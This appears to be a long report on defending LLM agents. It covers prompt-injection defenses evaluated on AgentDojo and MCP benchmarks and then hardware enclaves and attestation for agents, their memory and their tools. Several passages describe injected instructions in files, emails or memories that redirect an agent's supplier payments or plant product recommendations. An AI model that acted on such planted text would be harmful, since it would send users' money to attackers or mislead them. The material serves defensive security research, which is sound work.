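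Most of the remaining loss comes from tasks in which the agent has to read outside data before it can choose its next step. These make up about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A gate that allowed this would also let anyone who could edit the file direct the firm's money, so the firm should want the gate to refuse some of the lost tasks.

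CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. With its policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each model, about half as many as with them off. The policies blocked every attack in the attacked runs that finished, but many runs didn't finish. Garby and colleagues also cite a comparison on Slack tasks in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with policies on. TypeGuard, a rival system, completed 8 with policies on and 15 without them.

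Many attacks on this benchmark can be stopped without labels. Garby and colleagues divided its 144 banking combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack required a tool or file that the user's task would never need, so separating the plan from the data was generally enough to stop it. Labels and policies matter in the other 47, where the planned steps could also serve the attacker. The supplier payment belongs with these, because the attacker wants the agent to make the payment the employee asked for, but with a different account number.

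The research on CaMeL has passed peer review. Wang and colleagues list the FIDES paper as an unrefereed preprint and advise more caution about runtime enforcement than about better-reviewed topics. Garby and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system, also reported their reruns in a preprint.

### Getting the lost tasks back

That competing system, Randori, lets the planning model write an explicit exception, called an endorsement, into its program. An endorsement changes an untrusted value to a trusted one at a point that a reviewer can find. The planner must write the endorsement before it sees any untrusted data. With endorsement, Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

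In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the system blocked this attack but also failed some legitimate tasks that begin with a file. Garby and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that Randori's labels spread correctly through any program it runs. The proof doesn't cover whether an endorsement was wise, and they acknowledge that an over-permissive planner could endorse freely.

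Microsoft's PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, leaves endorsement to a person. It also gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, and requires the model to justify revealing a variable before doing so. Otherwise the model may read an untrusted email it doesn't need and block its own next step.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to label-based systems. An agent without label checks normally has to ask a person before every consequential action. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant in the editor Visual Studio Code, can make read-only tool calls on its own but needs the user's approval for others. People who see too many requests stop reading them, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue. If labels can show that an action is safe, the agent doesn't have to ask.

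They therefore measured how many tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals on average over the whole benchmark and FIDES needed 36.8, although FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

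Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants. They counted the approval requests an agent would have made and assumed that a person would answer them correctly. The agent needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, but the benchmark's user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which don't require reading untrusted text.

Endorsement can also make each approval riskier. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a to-do list with ten items. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten with one approval instead of ten. But a user who misses one planted item has approved it along with the other nine. For bank payments, a separate approval that shows the payee and amount seems worth the interruption.

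### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide which actions are consequential, which arguments must be trusted and who may read what. A few rules can be enough. For example, Costa and colleagues covered 27 AgentDojo tools with three policies.

Choosing the right rule is harder. CaMeLoT, the CaMeL extension from Nikolaou and colleagues, includes one that appears to suit the supplier case:

always(send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted)

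"Tainted" means derived from an untrusted source. The rule would stop the payment to the false account, but it would also stop most invoice payments, because the amount comes from an invoice the supplier wrote. The firm would do better to require an account number from a trusted source and compare the amount with its own purchase order. Spotting this problem takes someone who understands both the firm's payments and its software.

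CaMeLoT can help find such mistakes before the agent calls any tool. It converts the planner's program into a diagram of possible states, and a program called a model checker tests every path through the diagram against the policies. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the planner revises its program. This can catch a plan that omits a required approval request. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. It can also use a language model to turn a written requirement into a formal rule, and software then rejects rules that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. Neither step ensures that the rule means what its author intended.

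Labels can be wrong, so they need maintenance. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but someone may have shared it more widely. A tool's label is also only as reliable as the tool, so false account numbers from a compromised service would be labelled as trusted.

### False answers that trigger no action

The gate works only when the agent tries to do something. In one AgentDojo test, planted text tells the agent to recommend that the user visit a certain place because it is gorgeous. The agent makes no forbidden call and leaks nothing, so FIDES isn't designed to stop it. The companies that plant product recommendations in assistants' memories want this kind of result. A hostile email could similarly manipulate the quarantined model into returning an empty summary.

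Costa and colleagues suggest either labeling untrusted text in answers or barring it from them, though barring it could prevent a lot of useful work. Louck's design also allows untrusted memories in answers if their source is visible, and he says the problem is mitigated but not eliminated.

Labels on answers help only if people look at them. If an employee at the manufacturing firm asks the agent for the supplier's account number and then types it into the bank's website, the agent never requests a payment, so the gate cannot block the transfer.

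## How an enclave protects data, and how it proves itself

Memory scores, provenance records, source labels and action gates rely on ordinary software. If the manufacturing firm rents the computer that runs its payments agent, the cloud company's hypervisor runs underneath that software. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor could change the label on the supplier note from untrusted to trusted, or rewrite the gate so that it allows every payment. The intruder could also copy the bank credentials directly.

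Ordinary encryption doesn't prevent this. The firm can encrypt its memory store on disk and its traffic to the bank, but the agent has to decrypt a note before the model can read it. While the agent works, the note, the credentials and the decryption key are all in the computer's main memory in readable form. Security engineers call this data "in use", as opposed to "at rest" on a disk or "in transit" on a network. Forough and colleagues point out that the model's weights are exposed in the same way.

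The case for enclaves is that the processor has to handle the readable data anyway, and the operator can't change how the processor works. If the processor blocks all other access to that data, the operator can run the agent without seeing what it does. The firm's other options are weaker. A log root stored elsewhere lets the firm detect that the operator changed a record, but not that the operator read one.

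Sometimes the operator is the customer. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post from Confidential AI, which sells enclave software, describes a firm that has spent millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer. The customer will run the model on its own machines and could copy the weights if there were no enclave.

### Keeping the operator out of memory

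Most cloud enclaves are confidential virtual machines, in which the processor protects a whole virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. Its memory controller uses this key to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on its way back. The hypervisor never has the key, so if it copies the virtual machine's memory, it gets only ciphertext.

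Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the hypervisor still controls which physical memory each virtual machine uses. Without further checks, it could put back an older copy of an encrypted block or swap two blocks, even though it can't read them. The processor therefore tracks which virtual machine owns each block and stops the host's software from tampering with it. AMD's original Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) lacked this protection, which AMD added in a later version, SEV-SNP. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP for this reason.

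Disks and network cards can't read the protected memory either. To save a note, the virtual machine encrypts it with a separate key and puts the ciphertext in a shared buffer that the disk can read. The operator still carries all this traffic and can see its size and timing. Forough and colleagues warn that such metadata could reveal which tool an agent called or how often it searched its memory.

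### Measuring the code

The operator starts the virtual machine, so it could start one with altered software. To expose this, the processor computes a measurement, a hash of the software it loads. The details differ between platforms, but a common method adds one component at a time:

*M*ᵢ = H(*M*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ᵢ))

Here H is the hash function, *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th component (the firmware, then the operating system's kernel, then the start-up files), and ‖ joins two values end to end. *M*₀ is a string of zeros. Changing a component or the loading order changes the final value. The firm can compute the expected value in advance from the files it built.

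The measurement normally covers only what the machine loads at launch. This caused a problem in Confidential AI's version of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running packaged programs, called containers, on many machines. The company attests a whole machine at a time, so two sets of containers running different programs on one machine had the same attestation, and either could have obtained the other's secrets. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload, and its system now withholds the key if a workload runs with a different program or different settings.

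Agents have a similar problem with anything they install after launch. If the payments agent downloads a plugin, the measurement stays the same. The firm could list approved plugin hashes in the start-up files and have the software refuse any other plugin.

### The signed report and its checks

The software in the enclave can ask the processor for an attestation report. The report contains the measurement, details of the hardware's firmware, and a short field that the software fills in. The processor signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified.

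Gu and colleagues traced the checks for NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used to run AI models. The verifier, a program that checks the report, collects five certificates leading from the key that signed the report up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own copy, so that a compromised driver can't supply a fake one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then checks the report's signature, downloads signed reference values for the installed driver and firmware, and compares them with the report's 64 measurement records. Any mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state.

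Suppose that the firm uses a key broker, a program that releases a decryption key only after checking a report. The broker sends a new random number with each request. The enclave puts a hash of that number and of its own public key in the report's free field. The broker's checks should then defeat these tricks by a dishonest operator:

| The operator's trick | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Start a modified agent that copies passwords | The measurement is wrong |
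| Run the agent without an enclave and forge a report | The operator has no certified signing key |
| Send a genuine report from last week | The report doesn't match today's random number |
| Pass on a new, genuine report and intercept the reply | The broker encrypts the reply with the enclave's public key, and only the enclave can decrypt it |
| Use a machine with old, flawed firmware | The version is below the firm's minimum |

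The last check matters because researchers keep finding flaws. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on weaknesses in SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent technology, and say manufacturers have to fix them with timely updates. Attacks by people with access to the hardware are a harder problem.

The firm no longer has to trust the operator with its data, but it still has to trust the manufacturer. For the H100, NVIDIA makes the chip, certifies its keys, and publishes the reference values. These are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a protection to hold. The verifier is also part of it, because if it doesn't check the random number, it will accept an old report with a valid signature.

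### Starting the payments agent

Before the firm uses the cloud, it builds the agent's software and records the expected measurement. It encrypts the disk volume that holds the memory store, then gives the key and the approved measurement to the broker. The broker has to run somewhere the operator can't control, such as the firm's own office. Confidential AI runs its broker in an enclave. The start-up then goes as follows:

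1. The operator starts the virtual machine. The processor creates a temporary key for its memory and measures the software.
2. A small program in the virtual machine creates a key pair, contacts the broker and receives a random number.
3. The program requests a report from the processor, and another from the GPU if the model runs on one.
4. The broker checks the reports and the measurement.
5. The broker encrypts the volume's key with the program's public key and sends it.
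6. The program decrypts the key, opens the memory store and starts the agent.

The operator had the encrypted volume throughout, but the volume and its key were together only inside the enclave. The firm can deliver the bank credentials the same way, so the disk image that the operator stores never has to contain them.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* notes that attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. Attestation doesn't check anything the agent reads afterwards, so it wouldn't catch the false note about the supplier's account.

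### Restarts, updates and old copies

When the virtual machine restarts, it loses its temporary memory key and everything in memory. The encrypted volume remains on disk. The new virtual machine, perhaps on a different computer, goes through the same steps. Its measurement is unchanged, so the broker releases the same volume key. This is why Confidential AI keeps a long-lived key for stored data, separate from the processor's temporary one.

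An update changes the enclave's code and therefore its measurement, so the broker withholds the key until the firm approves the new value. The firm should also withdraw its approval of the old value, or the operator could start the outdated version and exploit a flaw that the update fixed. Anyone who can edit the list of approved measurements can approve a version that leaks the notes, so the firm should require two people to agree to each change.

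Some enclaves can store secrets without a broker, using sealed storage. In Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's measurement. The same code on the same chip can derive the key again after a restart, but different code or a different chip can't. Updating the code would therefore lock the enclave out of its own data. To avoid this, SGX can tie the key to the identity of whoever signed the code, but then any program from the same signer might be able to open the data. Cloud companies often move virtual machines between computers, so a broker usually suits them better.

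Neither method stops the operator from restoring old data. Suppose the firm found the false supplier note last week and deleted it. The operator could restart the agent from last month's backup of the encrypted volume. The key would still decrypt the backup, though the operator can't read it, and the agent would have the false note again. Forough and colleagues warn that enclaves give weaker guarantees about the continuity of stored data than about the identity of the code. The broker could prevent such a rollback by storing the latest root of the firm's memory log, which the start-up program would compare with the volume before the agent reads anything.

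### What each platform encloses

The main platforms differ in how much software is inside the protected area. A bigger area is easier to use but includes more code that could have a flaw.

| Platform | What it encloses | What the user must trust, besides the chip | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application, or one whole application | The enclosed code and often a small support library | Keys and other small, sensitive components |
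| Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) | A virtual machine | Its whole operating system and services, and Intel's control software | Complete cloud services |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Its whole operating system and services, and AMD's firmware | Complete cloud services |
| Arm TrustZone | One "secure world" on the chip | The device maker's secure operating system | Phones, cars and embedded devices |
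| Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) | A virtual machine, called a realm | The realm's operating system and Arm's control firmware | Newer Arm servers and devices |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | A protected region of GPU memory | NVIDIA's firmware and driver, and a confidential virtual machine on the main processor | Running large models |

Forough and colleagues conclude that no platform is best for everything. SGX limits how much memory an enclave can use efficiently, which makes it awkward to run a whole agent inside one. AMD encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key, so two agents in separate virtual machines can't easily share protected memory. CCA can support such sharing, but most of the evidence for using it with agents comes from research prototypes.

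Enclaves slow processing on ordinary processors only modestly if the setup is right. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models on Intel servers, with hardware and other support from Intel. On one processor, throughput and latency were 4.8% to 6.2% worse with SGX than on an unprotected machine, and 5.5% to 10.7% worse with TDX. Part of the TDX slowdown comes from running a virtual machine, which reduced performance by 1.8% to 5.4% even without protection.

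When a model was too large for one processor's memory and ran across two, the overhead rose to between 12% and 24% for TDX and as high as 230% for SGX, because neither places data efficiently in the memory nearest to each processor. Chrapek and colleagues also ran a document search system, including its database, in TDX, which made it 6% to 7% slower. This is the closest test to an agent's memory search, though it used standard document collections instead of an agent's notes.

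### Why GPU memory has to be protected too

Large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory. If only the main processor has an enclave, data is exposed when it moves to the GPU. GPU memory holds the model's weights and its key-value cache, the intermediate results the model saves for each token so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt to generate each new one. The cache can reveal the conversation. Forough and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a flaw that allowed one customer to reconstruct another's conversation from data left in shared GPU memory. An operator who could read the payments agent's cache might learn the supplier's account number without opening the memory store.

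NVIDIA GPUs first supported confidential computing in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for each type of traffic. The sender encrypts or signs data in a buffer that the host can see, and the GPU decrypts or checks it before using it. A firewall blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory. When the GPU leaves confidential computing mode, it deletes the keys and wipes the memory.

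Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 16 megabytes of the H100's control registers from the host. With protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what they mean. They also found that the driver encrypts the content of its management commands but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. A hostile host could track the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA.

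Sources disagree about whether the H100 encrypts its own memory. *C8s* (2026), a paper on Confidential AI's Kubernetes system, describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as extending hardware memory encryption to the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues say that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, and Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be readable there for the GPU to process them. These two accounts are more detailed and seem more reliable. If they are right, the H100 relies on the firewall to protect data inside it. Chrapek and colleagues expected the next generation, Blackwell, to add memory encryption, but when they wrote, no cloud company offered the Blackwell B100 in confidential mode.

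Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. For its eight-GPU Hopper systems, NVIDIA offers a mode that leaves this link unencrypted to improve speed, while Blackwell GPUs can encrypt it. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and the company calls its Rubin system the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. These are NVIDIA's claims, not independent test results.

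Processors and GPUs are also due to get a more direct connection, in which the GPU reads a virtual machine's protected memory over an encrypted link and neither side has to copy data through a shared buffer. Intel and AMD have versions of this, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that NVIDIA didn't yet support them on its confidential GPUs.

### How much slower GPUs become

Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4.4% to 7.5% on the H100, with the smallest losses on large batches and long inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with protection on and off. A well-tuned system lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, while standard serving software on a single GPU lost 35% to 39%.

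They traced much of the loss to the encrypted command channel. Each command to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simplified test, producing one set of tokens took 181 commands, and protection made it 2.41 times slower. Recording all the commands in advance and sending them as one unit reduced the slowdown to 4%. Protection still slowed training on eight GPUs by 10% to 13%, because the GPUs exchange so much encrypted data.

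Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells this technology, but their figures for untuned software are unfavourable to it. NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in a headline, while its results on newer Blackwell chips show losses of 1% to 7.5%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a noticeable delay for users, and recommends measuring each model separately instead of assuming a fixed overhead. A slowdown of a few percent matters little for the payments agent, but the firm should ask its cloud company how it has set up the software.

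### Cryptography instead of trusted hardware

Two cryptographic methods could protect data in use without relying on a chip maker's isolation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers, so that none holds all of it. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of these methods at 100 to 10,000 times, which would turn a two-second answer into one that takes between about three minutes and five and a half hours. Chrapek and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption can need minutes even for simple image recognition, and that it doesn't show whether the operator ran the right calculation. The methods may suit small calculations on very sensitive data, but they are far too slow for an agent that calls a large model dozens of times per task.

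## Running agents, their memory and their tools inside enclaves

Suppose the payments agent runs on an ordinary rented server and sends its prompts to a model that runs in an enclave elsewhere. The firm checks the model's attestation, so the people who run the model's data centre can't read the prompts or alter the replies. But the harness has to decrypt each reply on the rented server before acting on it. The server's operator can then change the account number before the harness calls the bank. The operator can also copy the agent's notes and the bank credentials, which never entered the enclave.

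Much of the research on enclaves for AI covers only the model call. Three of the seven systems that Forough and colleagues compared in detail protect a single exchange with a model. One of these, TEESlice, keeps the most revealing layers of a model in an enclave and runs the rest on an unprotected GPU. Forough and colleagues conclude that such results apply only partly to an agent's memory, its tool calls and its interactions with other agents.

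### Where each part can run

| Part of the agent | Where it can run | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model and key-value cache | Confidential GPU attached to a confidential virtual machine | Size and timing of requests |
| Harness and current prompt | Confidential virtual machine | Size and timing of network traffic |
| Stored notes | Encrypted disk, with decryption and search inside the enclave | Size and timing of reads and writes; the notes themselves, if the firm rents an unprotected vector store |
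| Credentials | Enclave memory | Whatever the agent sends to the service it logs in to |
| Tools | The agent's enclave, an enclave of their own, or an ordinary outside server | Every query that an ordinary outside server receives |
| Other agents | The same confidential virtual machine, or enclaves of their own | Messages to any agent that runs without an enclave |

Stored notes seem to be the least protected part in practice. Forough and colleagues say that no deployed confidential computing framework protects long-term vector stores. They suggest a store that runs in its own enclave and checks the requester's attestation before each search. It would have to serve several users and show where each result came from without revealing the rest of the index. In the meantime, the firm could keep its own store on an encrypted disk and search it inside the agent's virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues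 measured a small slowdown for document search, so this may be fast enough.

The firm can run some tools in the enclave with the agent, such as a script that matches invoices to orders. But the bank and the company register run their own computers, so they see whatever the agent sends them. The register could put its look-up service in an enclave and offer an attestation report. The firm would then know which program had answered, but not whether the register's data was correct.

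### Many agents in one confidential machine

The simplest way to enclose a whole agent is to give it its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that this scales poorly for a cloud service with many agents. A confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's SEV-SNP allows only about 500 of them on one host. All the code in such a machine also has the same privileges by default, so a hijacked agent could reach the software meant to supervise it.

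Omega puts many agents in one confidential virtual machine and connects it to an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. It uses a feature of AMD processors that divides the virtual machine into privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the software that manages the agents runs below it, and the agents and the model run at the lowest level. Agents can reach the network and disk only through the managing software, which checks each tool call and each message to another agent against a written policy. An agent starts in about a tenth of a second.

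Omega keeps the current session in protected memory and writes long-term memory to a log on ordinary storage, encrypting each entry. Each entry also carries a number from a trusted counter that only goes up. If the operator replaced the log with an older copy, Omega would detect the change because the numbers would be out of date. The log saves and returns an agent's state but isn't a vector store, so a developer who wanted similarity search would have to add it.

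Omega also gives the firm evidence of what the agent did. The user first attests the platform, which takes 8.3 seconds. Omega then measures the model (15.6 seconds) and the agent's code (1.6 seconds), and reuses these measurements for later requests. Each result comes with the relevant part of a tamper-evident log and a report that ties the result to the model, the policy and the user's input. The report adds about 0.2 seconds. After a fraud, the firm could prove which model requested the payment and which policy allowed it. Bodea and colleagues verified the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a program that checks security proofs, assuming that the hardware's own reports are sound.

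The researchers tested Omega's policies on five kinds of attack, such as a planted instruction to add 1,000 to the amount of every transfer. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the policies and never succeeded with them. Stopping the transfer attack depends on a person refusing the altered payment when Omega asks for confirmation. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so the result shows that Omega enforces a suitable policy, but not whether a firm would think of that policy beforehand.

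The policies also restored some of the legitimate work that the attacks disrupted, because the agent could change its approach after a refusal. With GPT-OSS-120B, the agent made the right tool call 99% of the time without an attack, 71.2% with a planted instruction in its context, and 81% with both the planted instruction and the policy. Bodea and colleagues didn't measure whether the policies block legitimate work when nobody attacks. The policy engine is ordinary software and would presumably have blocked the same calls outside an enclave, but running it inside one prevents the cloud operator from switching it off.

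The prototype doesn't yet include the separation into privilege levels, so Bodea and colleagues ran their tests without it. They estimate from a separate measurement that it would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate is believable, but nobody has yet shown that the barrier between agents works in the finished system.

### Separate enclaves that share memory

A firm may not want its agent in the same virtual machine as another company's. Separate confidential virtual machines normally can't share protected memory, so one has to encrypt each message and put it in a buffer that the hypervisor can read, and the other has to decrypt it. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for this on Arm's CCA platform, where a confidential virtual machine is called a realm. It changes the firmware that controls the realms so that two of them can share a region of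 memory that the hypervisor still can't access.

Both realms must agree to share memory. Their owners first check each other's attestation reports, each of which includes that realm's identifier. One realm then creates the shared region and names the other by its identifier, with permission to read or to read and write. The second realm sets aside a space of the same size and asks to attach. The firmware connects them only if it has a matching record from each. It gives a new identifier to every realm it starts, because a hostile hypervisor could otherwise shut down a realm that had passed its checks and start a different one at the same memory address.

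CAEC used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypted messages. Sharing one copy of a language model between two realms cut the system's total memory use by 16.6% to 44.4%. CAEC adds 1,825 lines, or 6%, to the firmware that every realm on the machine has to trust. The same approach would need new hardware on AMD's SEV-SNP.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses this shared memory to run an agent on a phone or similar device. The agent, the model and each outside application run in separate realms. Each company loads a public program into its realm, checks the attestation, and only then sends its private material, such as model weights or prompts. The companies don't have to trust each other or the phone's operating system.

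AgenTEE mostly protects the companies' property. The user has to trust the phone, because an ordinary app passes requests to the agent, so the operating system can see what the user types. The design also has no protected storage for notes kept between sessions.

Abdollahi and colleagues report an overhead of less than 5.15%. They used a prototype on a small hobbyist board because no commercial CCA hardware existed, and tested GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B with nine queries per setting. They timed only the exchange between agent and model, not outside applications.

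In the worst case, a GPT-2 reply took 98.25 seconds in realms and 93.45 seconds as ordinary processes. The model's own computation slowed by a larger percentage (6.57%), but the ordinary version lost over a second elsewhere, which narrowed the gap. Compared with ordinary virtual machines, the overhead was lower, at most 2.52%. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that replies this slow are a poor guide to performance on a modern phone. Forough and colleagues cite a 22% overhead for running a model on a device with CCA, so the overhead probably depends a lot on the setup.

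### What enclosing a large model costs

On the H100, Omega's throughput was less than 3% lower than an ordinary virtual machine's. Bodea and colleagues measured this under a light load, running Llama 3.1 8B at one request per second with up to 512 tokens per reply. The first token arrived after 31 milliseconds, compared with 23 in an ordinary virtual machine and 20 in a container, which gives weaker isolation. A person wouldn't notice the difference in a single reply.

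The gap was larger in complete tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, each step took on average 7% longer with Omega than with agents in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than with agents in containers. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments". Omega was 5% to 20% faster per step than a design that runs each agent in its own confidential virtual machine. These times exclude measuring components for attestation.

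Enclaves tend to add proportionally less overhead to larger models. Forough and colleagues cite TEECHAT, a private chat service on Microsoft's cloud, which had negligible overhead for models with more than 30 billion parameters because the model's computation took up most of the time. But most tests used models of between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, and few have covered models of 405 billion or more, or many agents competing for the same GPUs. Overhead also falls when the GPU handles many requests in one batch, but an agent that makes dozens of short calls may benefit less from this than a busy chat service.

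### Connections to tools and other companies' agents

An enclave on the firm's side doesn't verify which tool server the agent is talking to. AttestMCP, the MCP extension in *Breaking the Protocol*, adds certificates that state what each server may do. Companies such as Anthropic and JetBrains would issue them for their own products and recognise each other's. A commercial server would need proof of web domain ownership, and an open-source one would need proof of control over its software registry account. AttestMCP also marks text that a server sends to the model, since MCP lets servers submit prompts that look like the user's. It asks for the user's permission before data from one server influences a call to another.

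The evaluation used 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with plain MCP and 12.4% with the AttestMCP extension. AttestMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the agent had checked the server's certificate.

AttestMCP asks the user before each transfer by default, yet attacks that spread from one server to another reportedly succeeded against it only 8.7% of the time, the same rate as when all transfers were forbidden. With plain MCP, these attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time, and asking the user before each transfer cut this only to 31.7%. Forbidding all transfers cut it to 8.7%, but the agent then completed only 61.8% of its tasks instead of 94.2%. AttestMCP's other protections may account for the difference, or the final test may have used the stricter setting, in which case the agent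 would complete far fewer tasks than the headline figures suggest. The test also assumed that people read every request carefully, and it included no attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

Forough and colleagues' survey lists AttestMCP as backed by an enclave, but AttestMCP's design uses only certificates and message authentication codes. A tool company's cloud operator could therefore still read the tool's memory and copy its keys. Elsewhere, the survey describes letting a client check whether a tool server runs in an enclave as an unsolved design problem, which seems more accurate.

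Agents from different companies often communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025. Each agent publishes a card that describes its identity, skills and how to log in. *A2ABreak* (2026) notes that the agent's owner writes the card, that signing it is optional, and that all later trust depends on it. A fraudster could therefore publish a card for a "supplier verification" agent, and the payments agent would have little to check it against.

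BlockA2A adds outside checks to A2A. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), a later paper by the same group, it gives each agent an identifier that works across companies, records agents' actions on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly), and uses programs on the blockchain to decide who may do what. The blockchain helps when companies don't trust any one of them to keep the log. For a single firm, storing a copy of the log's root on its own computer would serve much the same purpose. The group has since replaced the blockchain with ordinary cryptography so the system can also run on small devices and on networks without an internet connection.

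### Chains of attestation

Attestation normally involves one enclave and one verifier that checks its report. Suppose the payments agent asks another company's verification agent whether a supplier's account is genuine, and the verification agent in turn asks a register. The payments agent checks the verification agent's report, and the verification agent checks the register's, so the payments agent's firm has seen no evidence about the register.

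The firm could ask for every report itself, but then each company would have to expose its systems to its customers' customers. Or it could accept the verification agent's word, which is reasonable only if the agent's measured code checks the register, the check was recent, and the firm meant to let the agent vouch for others. Forough and colleagues say that no enclave platform supports such chains natively and that no one has proposed a complete set of rules for them. Among the systems they compare, Omega comes closest because it measures each agent's code, model and tools before they can influence a result, but they judge that it doesn't fully trace results through long chains.

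A chain of valid reports would also not show whether the request had changed on the way. Each agent passes the task on in ordinary language, so "confirm this account" could become "update this account" by the third agent. A one-time authorisation of the kind Louck proposes, which names the tool, the payee and the amount, might help because the bank's software could compare it with the payment without interpreting the conversation.

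### Whether a complete framework exists

In May 2026, Forough and colleagues concluded that "no broadly established end-to-end framework" combined the available hardware protections for agents. Of the seven systems they compared, only CAEC fully protected the confidentiality of memory, and none fully ensured that evidence and results were fresh. Two of the survey's three authors, Kogias and Haddadi, also worked on CAEC, which is a reason for some caution about its good rating. This matters less for the overall finding, which is unfavourable to all the systems, including theirs.

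Later work has mostly dealt with identities, permissions and messages. *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, a preprint from June 2026, grew out of one company's need to let its agent safely use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. It offers its checks as an addition to MCP, and software without the addition ignores them. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports that A2A began supporting extensions in May 2026. A2A has four official example extensions, including one for timestamps and one for tracing messages.

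InterSAGE, from August, is broader and covers lasting identities, finding other agents, negotiating trust and tracing payments. A firm would still have to combine it with something like Omega to keep an operator out of the agent's memory, so the survey's conclusion appears to hold.

### Services already in use

Companies are already adopting confidential computing without a complete framework. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% said their organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it. The best-known consumer services, from Apple, Google and Meta, all protect requests to a model.

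Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple says that the servers keep nothing after they reply, and that they have no remote-login tool that staff could use to look at a request. The user's device encrypts each request only for specific servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it, and pays people who report serious flaws.

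Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Google says it keeps a user's data only as long as it takes to answer. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and found a timing weakness in the component that hides users' IP addresses. Google considered the weakness low-risk. NCC Group also concluded that the design greatly limits who could see users' data, unless Google as a whole decided to look.

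In April 2025, Meta described Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp features such as summaries of unread messages. It uses confidential virtual machines on AMD processors and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, and Meta says the system doesn't retain messages after the session. The phone checks the software's measurement against a ledger that another company keeps.

The services differ in whom the user has to trust. Apple makes the chips and runs the servers. A public log can show outsiders which software Apple claims to run, but the proof that a server really runs it comes from Apple's own hardware. Meta relies on AMD and NVIDIA for this proof, so it would need their help, or a flaw in their products, to fake it.

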